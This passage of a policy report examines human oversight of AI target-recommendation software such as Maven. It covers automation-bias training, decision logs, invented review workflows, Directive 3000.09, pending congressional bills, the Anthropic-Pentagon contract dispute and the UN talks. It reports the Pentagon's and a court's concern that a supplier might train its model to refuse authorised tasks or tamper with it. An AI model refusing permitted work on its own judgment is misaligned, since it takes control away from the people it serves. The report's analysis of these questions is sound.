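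Training can begin with how instructors describe the system. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their tissue-sample task with 175 students. When the AI was wrong, students who had been told nothing about its accuracy made errors 29 per cent of the time. The rate was 20 per cent among those told that the AI was 80 per cent correct, and 13 per cent among those told, equivalently, that it was 20 per cent wrong. Only the difference between the "20 per cent wrong" group and the uninformed group was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the task. The warning did not make students reject correct advice.

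In a later experiment, people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. Targeting staff probably need more specific lessons, drawn from real failures of their own system, and a plain list of what the software does not check. With such a list, Central Command's staff would have known whether Maven flagged outdated intelligence.

### Logs that allow reconstruction

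*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the doctor's final decision, then studying both the cases where the AI helped and those where the doctor changed a correct decision to a wrong one. A log of military targeting decisions should also keep a copy of each reviewer's screen, including any warnings, and record how long the reviewer spent on the decision. Investigators of the Vincennes disaster had no such record of the captain's display.

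A force can use its strike logs to discover that, say, one database keeps labelling schools as barracks, and remove the other mislabelled schools from its target list before anyone attacks them. This comes too late to stop the strikes already logged. An enemy who stole the logs would also learn how the force chooses targets, and staff may write entries to protect themselves if they expect investigators to use the logs against them. Santoro points out that military justice already separates honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Applying that distinction to what the logs reveal would give reviewers less reason to hide their doubts.

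### One building, two workflows

Suppose a target database lists a building as an enemy vehicle depot. The last confirmation is eight years old. Three years ago the depot closed and a clinic opened there. (The building and all the times below are invented.)

In an approve-or-reject workflow, software matches a record to a satellite image and displays "vehicle depot, 94 per cent". The reviewer sees a large flat-roofed building with vehicles outside, which fits the label, and approves the target after 40 seconds. The commander then approves the whole target list. The building is a clinic, and a missile hits it even though everyone followed the procedure.

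In the redesigned workflow, the commander has already ruled that a fixed site can go on the list only if its use has been checked in the past year and there is a recent image and a source that does not derive from the old record.

| Step | What happens | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit | Software blocks the eight-year-old record, and a clerk orders a new image | 1 minute |
| First look | An analyst who has not seen the label describes private cars, a queue at the door and no military vehicles, and chooses "cannot confirm" | 5 minutes |
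| Comparison | The software reveals the label "vehicle depot", and the analyst reports the conflict | 1 minute |
| Separate source | A second analyst, who does not know the first one's view, finds the address in a list of clinics | 12 minutes |
| Correction | A supervisor rejects the target, corrects the database and adds the clinic to the no-strike list | 5 minutes |

The age limit stops the strike, the first look raises a specific doubt, and the separate source settles it. This takes 24 minutes of staff time, plus perhaps six hours of waiting for the image. A valid target would not need the correction, but staff would spend two minutes checking live video just before the attack, for a total of 21 minutes. At that rate, checking 1,000 targets would take 350 staff hours, compared with 11 hours at 40 seconds each.

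Some errors would still get through. Suppose there are 100 such buildings, the first look raises a doubt about 60, and the separate source exposes 70 per cent of the other 40. That leaves 12. If the "separate" source had secretly copied the old record in half of those 40 cases, it would expose only 14 of them, and 26 wrong targets would remain. The survivors would mostly be of these kinds:

- Families have moved into a disused depot without changing how it looks or appearing on any list.
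- The enemy has planted evidence of military use in more than one place.
- The coordinates are wrong, so everyone has carefully checked a different building.
- People arrive after the new image. The final look at live video may catch this if they are outdoors.
- The commander's own rule is wrong, for instance because it counts every garage as a military depot, and each reviewer applies it correctly.

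The redesign also prevents some strikes on real targets. A depot that keeps its trucks indoors could look much like the clinic in the first step, and the second analyst may find nothing to confirm its use as a depot.

### When checking costs lives

The most serious objection to these measures is that delay can also kill people. A rocket launcher may fire on a town while an analyst is still completing the required paperwork. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours firm limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that whichever side observes and decides faster has a real advantage.

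Whether the delay is justified depends on the target. Suppose a check catches 60 per cent of errors and all lives count equally. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a suspected launcher is a civilian truck, and striking the truck would kill 10 people, checking saves 0.3 lives on average (0.05 × 10 × 0.6). But if the check takes ten minutes, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the launcher kills five people in that time, waiting loses one life on average, so the force should strike at once. For a building whose record is eight years old, with a 15 per cent chance of error and the same 10 people at risk, checking saves 0.9 lives on average. If the check takes six hours, and there is only a 1 per cent chance that the enemy uses the site to kill five people in that time, waiting loses 0.05 lives, so the force should check first. These numbers are invented, but a force could estimate real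 ones for each type of target.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the minimum, and it would not apply to defences against urgent threats such as incoming missiles. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive tap on the screen, but it is far too short to find out what a building is used for.

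Good design can also avoid some of the delay. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 doctors and other medical staff on 12 timed, simulated emergencies. The screen organised the patient's information as it came in and showed a recommendation only at the end, when many participants had already formed a view. Participants made more correct decisions than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong, and they took no longer. Targeting staff could likewise do the slow checks while planners are still preparing the strike. Preventing a wrong strike also has military value, because a missile that hits a clinic does not destroy the enemy's vehicles.

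Commanders need to be able to waive a check in an emergency, and someone outside the unit should count how often they do. A few waivers for launchers about to fire would be reasonable, but hundreds for fixed buildings on the first day of a war would be much harder to defend, especially if the force chose when to start the war.

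## Can laws, directives and contracts secure human oversight?

Commanders in a hurry have little reason to record that they waived a check unless a rule requires it. The law of war binds commanders whatever software they use, but it sets no maximum age for a target record and no minimum time for a review. Defence ministries, legislatures, suppliers and treaties could all set such limits. So far, most of the detailed US rules have come from the Pentagon, which can change them on its own.

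### A directive about weapons

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must leave its operator, and the commander in charge, able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

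The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and US officials have interpreted it flexibly. For a missile-defence system, human judgement may mean deciding when and where to switch the system on, so the directive does not guarantee a human in the loop.

The directive is meant to stop weapons from attacking targets that nobody chose, so it largely leaves out software that recommends targets. Maven proposes a target, but a person orders the strike and a separate weapon carries it out. A Tomahawk does not need the senior review either, because people choose its target. A person can therefore order a missile strike based on a wrong recommendation from the software without triggering that review.

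This omission now covers a lot of activity. A government version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, contributed to work in Maven that helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. This account comes from a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

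Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 favours speed over new restrictions. It created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and it instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Because the directive is not a statute, the board could waive parts of it, but there is no public sign that it has.

In April the Pentagon also revised its targeting manual without publishing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that US forces may eventually need completely autonomous ones. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true today,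 but the directive does not require the Pentagon to continue the practice.

### What Congress might add

Both chambers of Congress have drafted rules on military AI for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Section 1524 of the House version would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, which would cover Maven.

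Section 1647 of the Senate version also covers AI used in targeting. Commanders or operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop its use of force and understand the setting it operates in. Staff would train to question and override its output. The Pentagon would keep records of how systems select targets and a register of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, so the ban depends partly on the same loose phrase as the directive.

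Just Security points out that none of the Senate proposals specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs. An officer with 20 seconds per target and a working stop button might meet their requirements. A related bill, S.4682, published on GovInfo, has even weaker wording, requiring human supervision only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

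Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a more measurable test. Her bill would have let the defence secretary waive the ban for an autonomous weapon only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the weapon made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. To use the waiver, the Pentagon would have had to measure how often people make errors. The Senate committee removed the waiver, which makes the ban stricter but also removes that reason to measure human error.

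Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill expressly covers "lethal targeting support", according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). In comments to Responsible Statecraft, Roberto González, an anthropologist who studies military technology, questioned what such a law would achieve if a Pentagon official such as Emil Michael could approve the high-risk uses. His doubt also applies to the Senate text. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check whether systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

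The provisions on civilian harm are more limited. The law already requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year. Section 1046 of the Senate bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would add a report on how far the Pentagon has implemented its own civilian-protection instruction. It would not require the release of investigations such as the one into Minab, though separate bills are meant to do that.

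None of these provisions had become law by early December. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff have been negotiating a compromise, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still pressing for additions. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress, with Democratic majorities, must start again.

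### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier can also restrict the use of its software by contract. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, but that September the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, in The Vanguard USA, cites a court petition for Anthropic's account that it then offered to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

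The talks broke down in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports the Pentagon's position that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. The Pentagon also argued that a company opposed to some uses might tamper with its model.

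The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology only days before calling it a threat, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

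Lin found that Anthropic has no back door into models already running on national-security systems. This is compatible with the appeals judges' findings, which concerned restrictions that Anthropic builds in before delivery. Anthropic's motive did not matter to those judges. Anthropic replies that, on this reading, a law aimed at hostile foreigners could apply to every government contractor. If the ruling stands, any supplier that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks risks the same label.

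On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had announced no decision by early December. Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Lawfare, 2026).

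There are good arguments for and against suppliers setting limits, whatever the courts decide. Developers often know best how their models fail, and a company's refusal may be the only restraint while Congress has not legislated. But developers are unelected, and each may set different limits. A customer can also turn to another supplier, as the Pentagon did by signing a contract with OpenAI.

Anthropic's limits would not have protected the school in Minab either, because people approved that target. US forces kept using Claude in the Iran campaign during the dispute, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

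Contracts could do more for oversight if the buyer wrote the conditions. The Pentagon could require a supplier to state plainly what its software does not check, keep logs of what each reviewer saw, and pass tests with planted errors. Such terms would leave military decisions with the government.

### The UN talks, the declaration and Britain

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Their draft text includes measures to reduce automation bias among operators but sets no standard for how many errors an operator should catch.

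In November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

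After an all-night session on 21 November, nations agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV, 2026). The accord may carry no legal obligations, according to the Guardian's account in *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which attributes the talks' collapse to Russian objections.

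Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel joined neither treaty. In any case, a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven.

The US-launched Political Declaration of 2023 has a wider scope because it covers decision-support software as well as weapons. Its call to train users against automation bias therefore applies to people who review target lists. But the declaration is not legally binding and provides no inspectors or penalties. The US-China statement on nuclear decisions has the same weakness.

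Britain's defence ministry has a similarly broad rule. Its 2024 policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to AI across defence and makes named senior officers answerable for its responsible use. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase. The ministry checks its own compliance, and Overton complains that it fails to record civilian harm. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether the policy works.

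### When nobody is at fault

Suppose a clerk leaves an old record in a database, a developer omits a warning about its age, an analyst assumes that the software has checked it, and a commander approves the resulting target in a list of 1,000. A missile then hits a clinic. Each person made a small mistake or a reasonable assumption, and none meant to harm civilians.

Criminal law is hard to apply when an autonomous weapon hits civilians by mistake, because it judges one person's state of mind at a time. Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, analysed this problem in a 2021 article on the war crime of attacking civilians. Under the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the accused must have intended to direct the attack at civilians. It is doubtful that this covers someone who used a weapon knowing only that it might pick the wrong target. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia,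 however, accepted recklessness as sufficient for a similar crime.

A recklessness standard would cover a commander who overrode a warning, as CNN's sources say happened before the Minab strike, but probably not a reviewer who believed the software because of automation bias and so did not recognise the risk.

The gap in accountability existed before AI. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people over the 2015 hospital strike in Kunduz but charged none of them with a crime, and it punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. AI involves more people in a strike, some of them at companies that US law largely shields from liability.

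A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty, but a lawful accident creates no duty to pay. Crootof therefore proposes "war torts", modelled on the civil law of accidents. States would have to pay for the civilian harm they cause in war whether or not the attack was lawful, and victims would not have to prove which analyst or program was at fault. US payments are currently voluntary, and the Department of War decided against paying the victims at Ras Isa.

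Even modest payments could make checking targets worthwhile. If staff time costs $100 an hour, spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets costs about $33,000. At a hypothetical rate of $100,000 per death, preventing one strike that would have killed ten people saves $1 million. But commanders in a hurry are usually trying to save time rather than money, and a rich state might pay and change nothing. States would also have to accept the scheme, including those that bomb most and would therefore owe the most.

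### Binding rules or internal policy

| Instrument | Does it cover software that recommends targets? | Who checks compliance | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Largely not | Senior Pentagon officials | They refuse approval or discipline staff |
| House and Senate provisions (not yet law) | Yes | Pentagon officials and testers, with oversight by Congress | Hearings or funding cuts |
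| Anthropic's contract limits | Not if a person approves the target | Anthropic, without access to deployed models | It can withdraw or sue |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Each state checks itself | No penalty |
| British AI policy | Yes | The defence ministry | Internal action |

Internal policy has advantages because the Pentagon can update it when software changes and keep secret any details that would help an enemy. A statute that set a one-year age limit for every target record would be too loose for a mobile launcher and perhaps too strict for an airfield. But the officials who want a longer target list may also have the power to relax the policy.

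Legislation is harder to undo than a directive or contract, but it protects only what it specifies. Federal law requires the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, yet after Hegseth's staff cuts the center survived only on paper. A law that requires only "human judgment" could similarly be satisfied by a reviewer who has no time to review.

In a workable division of responsibility, Congress would require the Pentagon to have age limits and review times but let it set them. Congress would also require it to count every waiver and report how many planted errors its reviewers catch. The inspector general could audit the results and publish an unclassified version. Congress could withhold part of the money for expanding Maven until it received the report. The Senate bill already uses this method elsewhere, for instance by restricting funds for an airborne command post until the Pentagon reports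 how it will buy one.
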